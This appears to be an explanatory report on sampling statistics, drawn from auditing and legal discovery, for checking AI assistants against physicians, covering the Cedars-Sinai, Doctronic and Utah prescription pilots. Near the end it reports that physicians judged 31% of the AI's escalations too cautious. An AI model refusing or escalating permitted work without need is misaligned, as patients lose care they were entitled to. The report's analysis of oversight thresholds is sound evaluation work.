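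National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented some of his results in 1963. Errors in accounts are often so rare that a sample contains none, and a standard formula then estimates the total error as zero, with no margin of uncertainty. The estimate is hardly more reliable when the sample contains one or two errors. In one simulation with errors in 1% of items and samples of 100, the true error exceeded the calculated upper limit 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The same problem arises in evaluating an AI assistant with a high agreement rate, because the sample will contain few disagreements.

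### How an auditor samples dollars

Suppose a company's books show $10 million that customers owe. Half of it is in 100 invoices of $50,000 and half in 10,000 invoices of $500. A random sample of 100 invoices would contain about one large one. With monetary unit sampling, the auditor instead gives every dollar the same chance of selection:

1. Add up the recorded amounts, which come to $10 million.
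2. Divide the total by the number of draws. With 100 draws, the *sampling interval* is $100,000.
3. Pick a random dollar in the first interval, say the 37,000th, and then every 100,000th dollar after it.
4. Examine the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar. A $50,000 invoice has a one in two chance of selection and a $500 invoice one in 200, so about half of the draws fall on large invoices.
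5. Work out the fraction by which each examined invoice is too high, which auditors call the *taint*. If the books show $50,000 and the customer owes $30,000, the taint is 40%.
6. Use the taints to calculate an upper bound on the total overstatement.

An invoice larger than the sampling interval always contains a selected dollar, so auditors remove such invoices before sampling and examine them all. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, applies the same rule to every item for which auditors cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample, such as one that could by itself contain more error than they can tolerate.

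### Why 100 draws without an error leave room for $300,000

Suppose the auditor finds no errors in 100 draws. Some of the dollars on the books may still be wrong. If a fraction $p$ of them are, and each wrong dollar is entirely wrong, the chance that 100 draws miss them all is $(1-p)^{100}$. That chance is 37% when $p$ is 1%, 13% when it is 2% and just under 5% when it is 3%. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance equals 5%. For $n$ draws:

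$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3.0}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 100 draws the exact answer is 2.95%, which auditors often round to 3%. On $10 million that is $300,000, or three sampling intervals. The factor of 3 depends on the confidence level and would be 4.6 at 99% confidence.

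The same rule applies to any count of independent cases: if there are no errors in $n$ cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They took the formula from the statistician Hanley and stated it for samples of more than 30 cases. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can rule out only death rates above about 5%, which is still a high limit for a routine procedure.

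One error raises the bound. The auditor now needs the largest error rate at which a sample would still contain at most one error 5% of the time. If $\lambda$ is the number of errors to expect in the sample at that rate, a standard approximation for rare events gives

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 4.74$$

An invoice for a debt that does not exist would therefore raise the bound from 3.00 to 4.74 intervals, an increase of 1.74. Stringer's method multiplies that increase by the taint. For an invoice overstated by 40%, the bound is 3.00 + 0.40 × 1.74 = 3.70 intervals, or about $370,000. Without the approximation, the bound would be $363,000.

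The best estimate of the overstatement is 40% of one interval, or $40,000. The bound is much higher because 100 draws could easily have missed other errors. The auditor compares the bound with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error that the accounts could contain without misleading a reader. If the tolerable misstatement is $350,000, the account fails because of this one error, but would have passed if the sample had contained none. The auditor would need 300 draws without an error to bring the bound down to $100,000.

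When National Academies Press published its review, nobody had proved that Stringer's bound always holds at the stated confidence, but simulations suggested that it does and that it is often too high. For 100 draws with one taint of 25%, it comes to 3.38% of the total, while a more complicated method gives 2.99%. A bound that is too high may lead the auditor to test more items or ask the company to correct accounts that were sound. An organisation that used Stringer's bound to evaluate an AI assistant would sometimes keep human review for longer than it needed to.

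### Replacing dollars with harm

An evaluator can use the method on AI suggestions by replacing an invoice's recorded amount with the harm that the worst mistake on a case would do. The clinic inbox in the earlier example had 9,500 low-stakes messages with a stakes weight of 1 and 500 high-stakes messages with a weight of 50, for a total of 34,500 units of harm.

| | Financial audit | Clinic inbox |
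|---|---|---|
| Total at stake | $10 million | 34,500 units |
| Interval with 100 draws | $100,000 | 345 units |
| Chance of selection, large item | 50% for $50,000 | 14.5% for 50 units |
| Chance of selection, small item | 0.5% for $500 | 0.29% for 1 unit |
| Taint | Overstatement ÷ recorded amount | Cost of the disagreement ÷ cost of the worst mistake |
| Bound with no errors | $300,000 | 1,035 units |
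| Bound with one taint of 40% | $370,000 | 1,275 units |

The taint comes from a cost table. The triage table assigned 10 to calling an emergency "urgent" and 50 to the worst mistake, so the taint of that disagreement is 10/50, or 20%.

This sampling also simplifies the formula for risk-weighted agreement. A serious message has 50 times the stakes weight of a routine one, but it is also 50 times as likely to be drawn, so its sampling weight is one fiftieth as large. The two weights cancel, so every draw counts the same and risk-weighted agreement is one minus the average taint. If one draw in 100 has a taint of 40% and the rest have none, agreement is 99.6%. The upper bound on harm becomes a lower bound on agreement, here 96.3%.

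A bound of 1,035 units could mean that the assistant is wrong on about 21 serious messages or on 1,035 routine ones, so the evaluator also needs a bound for each bucket. About 72 of the 100 draws will fall on serious messages. If none of them contains an error, the error rate in that bucket could still be 4%, or 21 messages in 500. If the other 28 draws are also free of errors, the error rate on routine messages could still be about 10%. A clinic that plans to hand over only the routine messages should review far more of them, which it can do by setting the number of reviews in each bucket directly. A regulator that allows less review once the agreement rate meets a threshold should specify whether the observed rate or its bound has to meet it.

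AI evaluators could also adopt auditors' rules for items that can't be tested and errors that look like one-offs. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), used for audits of US federal agencies, counts an item as an error if the auditor cannot test it, perhaps because a document is missing, and no other suitable test is possible. An AI evaluator who instead swaps a case that has an incomplete record for an easier one will probably overstate agreement. The manual also says to project every error onto the whole population unless there is highly persuasive evidence that the error is unrepresentative, and the audit director has to approve any exception. Developers should need equally good evidence to discard a failure as a one-off.

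### Why each result must be divided by its chance of selection

The evaluator corrects for the extra high-stakes cases in the sample by dividing each result by the case's chance of selection, which is the same as multiplying it by the sampling weight.

When every item has the same chance of selection, the auditor can project the total error by dividing the error found in the sample by that chance. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Each item had a one-in-20 chance of selection, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

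With monetary unit sampling, an item's chance of selection depends on its dollar value. GAO gives an example with a sampling interval of $300,000 and two errors. A $500,000 item is overstated by $50,000, and a $1,000 item by $100. The large item was certain to be selected, so its error counts as $50,000. The small item had a 1 in 300 chance, so its error is divided by 1/300 and counts as $30,000. The total is $80,000. Without dividing by the chance of selection, the total would be $50,100, and the auditor would almost ignore the small item, although it is the only evidence about hundreds of others like it. GAO describes the calculation as multiplying the taint (the error as a share of the item's value) by the interval, and 10% of $300,000 gives the same $30,000.

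Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this correction in *DepthBenchCAD*, which evaluates AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design. A good program should still produce a valid part after someone changes, say, the diameter of a hole. An automated judge decided whether each edited part passed or failed. To check the judge, two experts independently labelled 800 records without knowing its verdict or which system had written the program. The sample contained 20 records for each combination of five AI systems, four types of edit and the judge's two verdicts.

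Half of the sampled records for each system were therefore ones that the judge had failed. Without a correction, the judge would appear to fail 50% of records for all five systems. Yang and colleagues weighted each record by the number of records in its group divided by the number sampled. With these weights, the judge failed 9.6% of records from the system that used GPT-4.1 mini and 44.6% from the one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the experts, the true failure rates were 9.1% and 48.3%. The judge caught every failure by the first system but only 92.4% of failures by the second, so it was most lenient on the system that failed most often.

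The weights matter most when the judge passes a part that should have failed. For GPT-4.1 mini, a sampled pass represented on average about nine times as many records as a sampled failure, so one mistake among the passes would have changed the estimate much more than one among the failures.

Weighting does not correct for similarity between cases. Yang and colleagues also tested intervals that should contain the true failure rate 95% of the time. When the researchers treated all programs as independent, the intervals contained the true rate 91.8% of the time on average, and only 86.8% of the time for the system that used GPT-5.5. Accounting for which programs came from the same design task raised the average to 95.3%.

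The $3/n$ rule has the same limitation. None of the 128 ChatGPT Health responses to textbook emergencies undertriaged the case, so the rule would put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.3%. But the responses covered only four emergencies, and four independent cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of more than 50%.

### Dangerous cases filed as low risk

Monetary unit sampling is poor at detecting understated amounts. If someone records a $50,000 invoice as $500, its chance of selection falls from one in two to one in 200. An invoice recorded at zero has no chance of selection, so auditors have to examine such items separately. For this reason, GAO recommends the method mainly for finding overstatements. But National Academies Press describes a study of audit data in which errors in purchases and in what companies owed their suppliers tended to be understatements.

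The AI equivalent is a dangerous case in the low-risk group. An invoice has an amount on it, but the harm a mistake could do can only be estimated until an expert reads the case. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 9,500 low-stakes messages are serious. One might be a request to renew a skin cream in which the patient also mentions chest pain. Each of the 20 has a 1 in 345 chance of appearing in a sample of 100 draws, so there is about a 94% chance that the sample includes none of them.

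These messages also invalidate the upper bound of 1,035 units that follows from finding no errors. The calculation assumes that an error cannot exceed the recorded amount, but a mistake on one of these messages could do 50 times the recorded harm. The 20 messages add only 20 units to the clinic's total but could cause 1,000 units of harm.

The problem is worse when the assistant sorts the messages itself. If it overlooks the chest pain, it will probably file the message as low risk and suggest a routine answer, which puts its most dangerous mistakes among the messages that reviewers check least.

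The remedy is a separate random sample from the low-risk bucket, in which every message has the same chance of selection. The reviewer first decides whether each message belongs in the bucket, preferably without seeing the assistant's suggestion. If a sample of 300 contains no serious messages, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1%, or 95 messages in the bucket. At 50 units each, mistakes on all 95 would do 4,750 units of harm, more than four times the bound from the main sample. To lower the bound to 20 messages, the clinic would need to review about 1,400 without finding a serious one.

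That is a lot of reading for a doctor, and auditors have a less laborious method that can supplement it. PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find missing items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor can instead look for unrecorded sales by checking whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts, and for unrecorded debts by starting from payments the company made later. Similarly, a clinic could take patients who went to hospital within a week of sending a message and look up how the assistant had filed it. This would find some of the worst mistakes quickly, but it would miss patients whose messages were misfiled but who did not need hospital care, and those who went to a hospital that does not share its records.

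### How lawyers check the documents they set aside

Lawyers in the United States use a similar check. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a large company may search millions of files for them with keywords or software. The files that the search or the reviewers reject form the *null set*, and the fraction of it that is relevant is called *elusion*. Lawyers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set.

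*City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) concerned the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The plaintiffs wanted a sample of the null set (the documents the search did not return) large enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which takes about 2,400 documents under the usual formula. The company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it, and the court found the sampling reasonable and proportionate.

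A search can miss most of the relevant documents even when the elusion rate is low. In a patent dispute, the company Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after a round of searches. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the null set would contain about 490 relevant documents, nine times as many as the company had handed over. With two relevant documents found, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 6.3 divided by the sample size, which corresponds to about 1,550 relevant documents in the null set.

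In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, the court appointed Favro as special master to settle such disputes. He noted that parties sometimes agree to stop searching when elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%. In this case, a 2% benchmark would have allowed almost 12,000 missed documents. Favro wrote that a low rate may not be enough when the null set is large and relevant documents are rare. One additional search term had already turned up 28 more documents, all relevant, and he ordered Deal Genius to review another 50.

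The clinic should make the same comparison. A 1% bound on misfiled messages could still leave 95 serious messages in the low-risk bucket. With 500 in the high-stakes bucket, that would be 16% of all serious messages. If the random sample turns up even one, the clinic can search the whole low-risk bucket for similar wording, as Deal Genius's opponent did with its extra search terms. It can't use that search to estimate how many serious messages remain, because findings from hand-picked items apply only to those items, as GAO warns. For a new estimate, the clinic has to draw another random sample.

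## Virtual urgent care: judging who was right when AI and doctor disagreed

An evaluator can learn from a well-drawn sample how often an AI and an expert disagree, but not which of them was wrong. Having another expert adjudicate can separate the AI's errors from the first expert's, which the agreement rate counts alike. Two 2025 studies of online urgent care used this method. AI and physicians agreed in 57% of visits in one study, and their treatment plans matched in 99% in the other, but these figures cannot be compared because the studies defined a match too differently.

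### 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, has a virtual clinic that uses an AI system from K Health. Patients spend five minutes answering about 25 questions in an app. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

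*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's suggestions with the physicians' final decisions. Adults with acute symptoms made 1,023 visits between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers kept the 733 visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had found the AI accurate on these. They excluded 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI had withheld its recommendations and 45 handled by a clinician other than a physician, which left 461.

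For assessing risk, the most important exclusion is the 133 visits in which the AI only suggested considering an emergency referral. It does this, and withholds its other advice, when the probability that the patient needs a referral is in an intermediate range. This safeguard is sensible, but it removed a fifth of the visits with complete records, the ones whose urgency was hardest to judge, so the results apply only to visits in which the AI was confident. Shahriar's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a physician's appraisal, lists this among the study's main limitations.

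Physicians could see the AI's recommendations by scrolling down, but nobody knows how often they did. If some read and followed the advice, the agreement rate is higher than it would have been in a blinded review.

A visit counted as a match only if the AI and the physician gave the same diagnosis group, medication and dose, types of laboratory test, non-urgent referrals, and urgent referrals. They agreed on all five in 262 visits (56.8%). Overall agreement can be this low even when agreement on each item is high. If two doctors agreed on each item 90% of the time, and the items were independent, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time.

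### How the adjudicators rated each side

Four physicians with at least ten years of experience adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements. Two of them independently read each case, including the patient's answers and a transcript of the video visit. They rated the AI's and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection counted as inadequate, and failing to send a seemingly urgent case to the emergency department counted as potentially harmful. If the two ratings were more than one level apart, a third adjudicator joined them to discuss the case.

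Each adjudicated agreement had a sampling weight of 3.08, because the adjudicators read only about a third of them. Without the weights, disagreements would have made up 70% of the results instead of 43%. The weighted ratings were:

| Rating | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

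The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3% and the two equal in the rest. So the physician did better in fewer than half of the disagreements that an agreement rate would have counted against the AI.

The AI had a smaller share of both inadequate and potentially harmful decisions than the physicians, so it does better no matter how much more weight harmful decisions get. But its lead on harmful decisions is uncertain, because such decisions account for only about 13 of the AI's visits and 21 of the physicians', and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.4% to 5.2% for the AI and 2.9% to 7.3% for the physicians).

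The AI's lead also varied by symptom. For urinary symptoms, the adjudicators preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred the AI and the physician equally often, each in 14.4% of visits.

Adjudicators also recorded why one side did better, which an agreement rate cannot show. Physicians most often fell short by omitting laboratory tests, departing from guidelines or not referring patients for an in-person examination. The AI unnecessarily sent some young, healthy people with COVID-19 to the emergency department. It also did worse when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, or when the physician could see something the patient had not described, such as oral thrush. A clinic could use the AI to check for missing tests and have physicians handle complaints that need a visual examination.

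### 500 visits at Doctronic

The second study comes from Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. The researchers all own shares in Doctronic. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The clinician received this note before the video visit and then wrote a second note.

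OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether the two notes matched, following written rules:

| What had to match | Rate |
|---|---|
| The AI's first diagnosis and the clinician's | 81% |
| Any of the AI's top four diagnoses and the clinician's | 95.4% |
| The treatment plans | 99.2% |

GPT-4 could count two diagnoses as a match if they were similar, or if one was a more specific form or a complication of the other. For instance, "lower back pain" matched "sciatica", and "leg swelling" matched "deep vein thrombosis", a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. An AI that wrote "leg swelling" when the clinician had diagnosed a clot might give false reassurance, but this rule would count the pair as a match. The instructions also told GPT-4 to reject diagnoses that would lead to fundamentally different treatment, so it might have rejected such a pair in practice, but the two rules conflict in the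 cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic's own web page, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), nevertheless describes the 81% as diagnostic accuracy for "exact matches".

### How diagnoses can differ while treatment plans match

Different illnesses often have the same treatment. In one visit, the clinician diagnosed a viral infection and the AI diagnosed viral pharyngitis (a sore throat caused by a virus), but both planned to treat a viral infection of the upper airways. Hayat and colleagues argue that it is better to compare treatment plans than diagnoses, because a first diagnosis is often uncertain and the plan determines what happens to the patient. This is a good argument if matching plans are defined strictly enough to catch differences that matter.

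The standard for a match was loose. Two plans could match if their core approach was similar, if one contained everything in the other and more, or if only one called for a test but both led to the same treatment. A single-phrase plan could match a long one.

In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral infection as most likely and suggested a strep test, with amoxicillin only if it was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 classed the diagnoses as different but the plans as matching. Under the Cedars-Sinai definition, this visit would have counted as a disagreement. In the plan section of the note, the clinician wrote little more than that they had reviewed the plan "from intake" with the patient. That probably means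 the AI's plan, in which case GPT-4 was partly comparing the AI's plan with the same plan.

The plans matched in 496 of the 500 pairs (99.2%), but when GPT-4 rated how similarly a doctor would understand the patient from each pair of notes, the average was only 6.1 out of 10. A test that nearly every pair passes can't do much to distinguish a good assistant from a mediocre one. To interpret the 99.2%, researchers could compare each AI plan with a clinician's plan for a different patient with a similar complaint. If 95% of those also matched, the figure would mostly reflect how alike urgent-care plans are. Doctronic has since cited the 99.2% figure in a proposal to the state of Utah, which is attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

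The definition of a match makes a large difference in other studies too. In an earlier evaluation of K Health's system on 102,059 virtual visits, clinicians chose the AI's first diagnosis in 60.9% and some diagnosis on its list in 84.2%, according to the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. In *POET* (2026), which tested AI suggestions for who may join a clinical trial, an AI judge gave the same score as clinicians 77.2% of the time on a four-point scale. Merging the four grades into two raised this to 88.3%. The researchers had already dropped 55 of the 200 ratings because the clinicians disagreed with each other.

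Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) found a still wider gap in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, which tested a language model on the records of 277 patients in England. The model flagged every patient who had a problem with their medication, a sensitivity of 100%, but it got all the problems and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. Sensitivity is the relevant measure for a clinic that uses the model to choose which records a pharmacist should read, but a clinic that lets it change prescriptions needs to know how often it gets both the problems and the remedy right.

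### Where the 36.1% comes from

A physician reviewed the visits in which GPT-4 had found that the first diagnoses differed. Hayat and colleagues report 97 such visits, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95.

| Physician's judgment | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI better | 35 | 36.1% |
| Clinician better | 9 | 9.3% |
| Same diagnosis after all | 36 | 37.1% |
| Could not tell | 17 | 17.5% |

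The AI was better in 36.1% of the differing diagnoses, which is 7% of all visits. This result depends on the judgment of one physician, who knew which notes came from the AI. The researchers considered blinding the physician but found it impractical because the AI's style was recognisable after a few pairs.

The AI's notes were also much fuller. Clinicians often wrote "see intake" instead of repeating what the AI had recorded, so a reviewer comparing the reasoning in two notes may partly be rewarding the more complete note. In one example, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms. The AI suspected kidney stones and suggested urine tests and a scan. The reviewer preferred the AI's note, and testing seems reasonable, but the study does not establish whether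 she had a kidney stone.

GPT-4 had wrongly rejected 36 matching pairs of diagnoses, mostly because the clinician's wording was vague. Counting them as matches would raise the agreement rate from 81% to about 88%. But the physician did not review the 405 pairs that GPT-4 had accepted, so the review could only raise the agreement rate.

AI judges can be more accurate than GPT-4 was here, where its verdict that two diagnoses differed was right in at most 61 of 97 cases (63%). In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked several AI judges and found that at least 95% of each judge's positive verdicts were right. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), 12 senior physicians repeated an AI judge's work. The judge matched their consensus on every diagnosis, while individual physicians matched the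 consensus 92.67% of the time on average.

Judging whether care is safe appears to be harder. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with clinicians on six aspects of health advice. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, where their scores were within one point of each other 79% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. Evidence that GPT-4 can recognise when two names refer to the same illness would not show that it can tell whether two treatment plans are equally safe.

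### Mistakes that AI and doctor share

Shared mistakes stay hidden if adjudicators read only the disagreements. How much that matters depends on the second part of the AI's true error rate:

$$\text{AI error rate} = d\,a + (1-d)\,s$$

Here $d$ is the share of cases in which the AI and the doctor disagreed, $a$ is the share of those disagreements in which the AI was wrong, and $s$ is the share of agreements in which both were wrong. Adjudicating disagreements measures $a$ but not $s$.

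Even a small $s$ can matter, because agreements are usually far more common than disagreements. In the Doctronic study, the physician preferred the clinician's diagnosis in nine visits. If 2% of the 405 matching pairs were shared mistakes, that would add about eight more visits. A review of 100 randomly chosen matches that found no mistakes would have given an upper bound on $s$ of about 3%, or 12 pairs.

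Shared mistakes are easier to count when researchers know the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They adopted its answer in 395 of them, and 16 of those answers were wrong. They rejected its answer in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 71. An agreement rate based on the final diagnoses would count the 16 shared mistakes as successes and all 104 rejections as failures of the AI.

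The Cedars-Sinai adjudicators could find shared mistakes because they also read a sample of visits in which the AI and physician agreed. They rated both the AI and the physician potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits, about two-thirds of the 2.8% in which they rated the AI potentially harmful. The two may have made different mistakes in some of these visits, but having a physician make the final decision did not prevent a potentially harmful one. An organisation that uses human review as a safeguard should not assume it will catch most of the AI's potentially harmful errors.

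However, the sample included only 85 agreements. Even if none had involved a harmful decision, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions among agreements would have been about 3.5%, higher than the AI's rate for all visits.

### Why adjudicators can also be wrong

Adjudicators have much the same training as the experts they judge, so they may miss the same things. If most physicians overlook a particular warning sign, a panel of physicians may approve a decision that doesn't account for it. The AI may miss it too, since K Health trained it partly on records from a telehealth clinic.

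Adjudicators also disagree with each other. In 114 of the 199 Cedars-Sinai disagreements, the first two ratings were far enough apart to require a third adjudicator. Shahriar asks why the ratings differed so much over simple complaints, and whether the discussions tended to favour the AI or the physicians. The adjudicators' final ratings had an average kappa of 0.756, but that was after they had discussed the hardest cases. They also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and employees of K Health, which paid for the study, were involved in the adjudication.

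Adjudicators can agree more consistently when the question is narrower. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent adjudicators assessed diagnoses rather than a patient's whole care, and reached a kappa of about 0.90. An evaluator could first ask adjudicators whether a decision missed an emergency, then whether it was optimal.

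Even adjudicators who agree can judge only what is in the record. The Cedars-Sinai panel read transcripts but did not see the videos, so they could not tell how ill a patient looked. Later records may not show who was right, either. Before their main study, Normand and colleagues checked whether past medication reviews could serve as the right answers. Patients' medication changed within three months about as often after reviews that had recorded a problem (30.8%) as after those that had recorded none (30.2%), so the researchers asked a clinician to judge each case instead. Neither urgent-care study followed its patients after the visit. Calling patients a week later, including some whose AI and doctor had agreed, could reveal mistakes that nobody reading the notes would notice.

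## Prescriptions in Utah: agreement rates as the condition for less review

Utah lets companies run a medical AI with less physician review if they show that it agrees with physicians. At first, a physician checks every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. If the AI agrees with them often enough, physicians check prescriptions after it has sent them, and later check only a sample.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs these pilots with the Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates physicians. Together they can suspend a rule, such as the requirement that a licensed clinician authorise every prescription, for one company for up to 12 months at a time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool ordinarily has to reach a set agreement rate with the clinicians who check it before it moves to lighter monitoring. A company that misses a benchmark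 cannot advance.

### The stages of each pilot

Doctronic, the company behind the study of 500 urgent-care visits, signed the first contract in October 2025. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It verifies the patient's identity, asks for a photo of the label or pill bottle, and checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either recommends renewal or sends the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

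Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists *hard stops*, which are findings that require the AI to hand the case to a human. They include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects.

Nolla Health's AI has a wider role, because it diagnoses acne from a scan of the patient's face and chooses a new treatment from eight creams and gels. Nolla began offering prescriptions on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's pilot lasts 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

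| Pilot | Review before sending | Review after sending | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original contract) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | No number |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | More than 98%, then more than 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

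The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made agreement with physicians a benchmark in Doctronic's contract but set no figure for it. The contract requires Doctronic to report agreement separately for the renewals its AI accepts and those it denies, which helps show whether the AI more often accepts renewals it should deny or denies ones it should accept.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that in Doctronic's first stage, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed contract instead required review for the first 250 patients in total. The state later amended the contract, so each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the state's approval.

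Doctronic was still in the first stage of the pilot after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state decides separately whether to extend it.

August AI plans to renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs for chronic conditions, starting with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The state announced this pilot in October 2026, along with pilots from Nolla and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic floor physical therapy. August AI and Expect Fitness both need written approval before reducing human oversight.

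Utah says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher. Legion must meet a higher threshold for psychiatric drugs than Nolla must for acne creams. But Doctronic, which has the widest range of drugs and some of the most dangerous, signed a contract with no threshold.

### What a 98% threshold lets through

Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests. Five disagreements would give exactly 98%, so it can have at most four. With four, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6%, well above the 2% that the threshold seems to imply.

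Suppose the requests are independent and the AI disagrees with physicians at a true rate of $p$. Its chance of passing is the sum of its chances of having zero, one, two, three or four disagreements:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

For the next stage, which requires more than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests, the sum runs up to nine disagreements.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 requests | Chance of passing on 1,000 requests |
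|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would therefore pass the first stage about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail it about 11% of the time. The 1,000 requests are a much better test, but by the time a physician reads them, the AI has sent the renewals to a pharmacy. If an AI with a 3% rate reached this stage, physicians would disagree with about 30 of the 1,000 renewals. Stopping at the tenth disagreement could prevent some of these, because ten disagreements already rule out a pass. This AI would reach the tenth after about 330 requests on average.

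Repeated attempts would weaken the threshold. If a company could try again with 250 new requests after each failure, an AI with a 3% rate would pass within three attempts about a third of the time. A regulator could require a larger sample after each failure, or evidence that the company had fixed the cause.

Real requests are not all independent. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the AI makes an error about such a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the error for each drug, so 250 requests from 100 patients would provide less evidence than assumed in the table.

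Nolla's threshold is looser. Five disagreements among its first 100 patients would meet the 95% requirement, but the upper bound on the true disagreement rate would be about 10%. The state describes the requirement as covering "hundreds of cases", so it may include more than the first 100 patients. With 15 disagreements in 300 cases, the upper bound would be about 8%.

For acne creams, a loose threshold may be good enough. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. The state accepts no misses on the hard stops, which cover more serious possibilities, such as treating someone who is pregnant. In effect, this gives a missed hard stop so much weight that no number of correct prescriptions can offset it.

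However, a rule of zero misses tests the AI only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If the first 100 patients include ten of these, an AI that misses one in ten on average would still have about a 35% chance of catching them all. Nolla could test the AI better by adding invented patients who are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible.

### Doctronic's results from the first five months

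In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician reviewer endorsed 91% of the recommended renewals, and a second physician reviewed the rest. Overall, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% too cautious.

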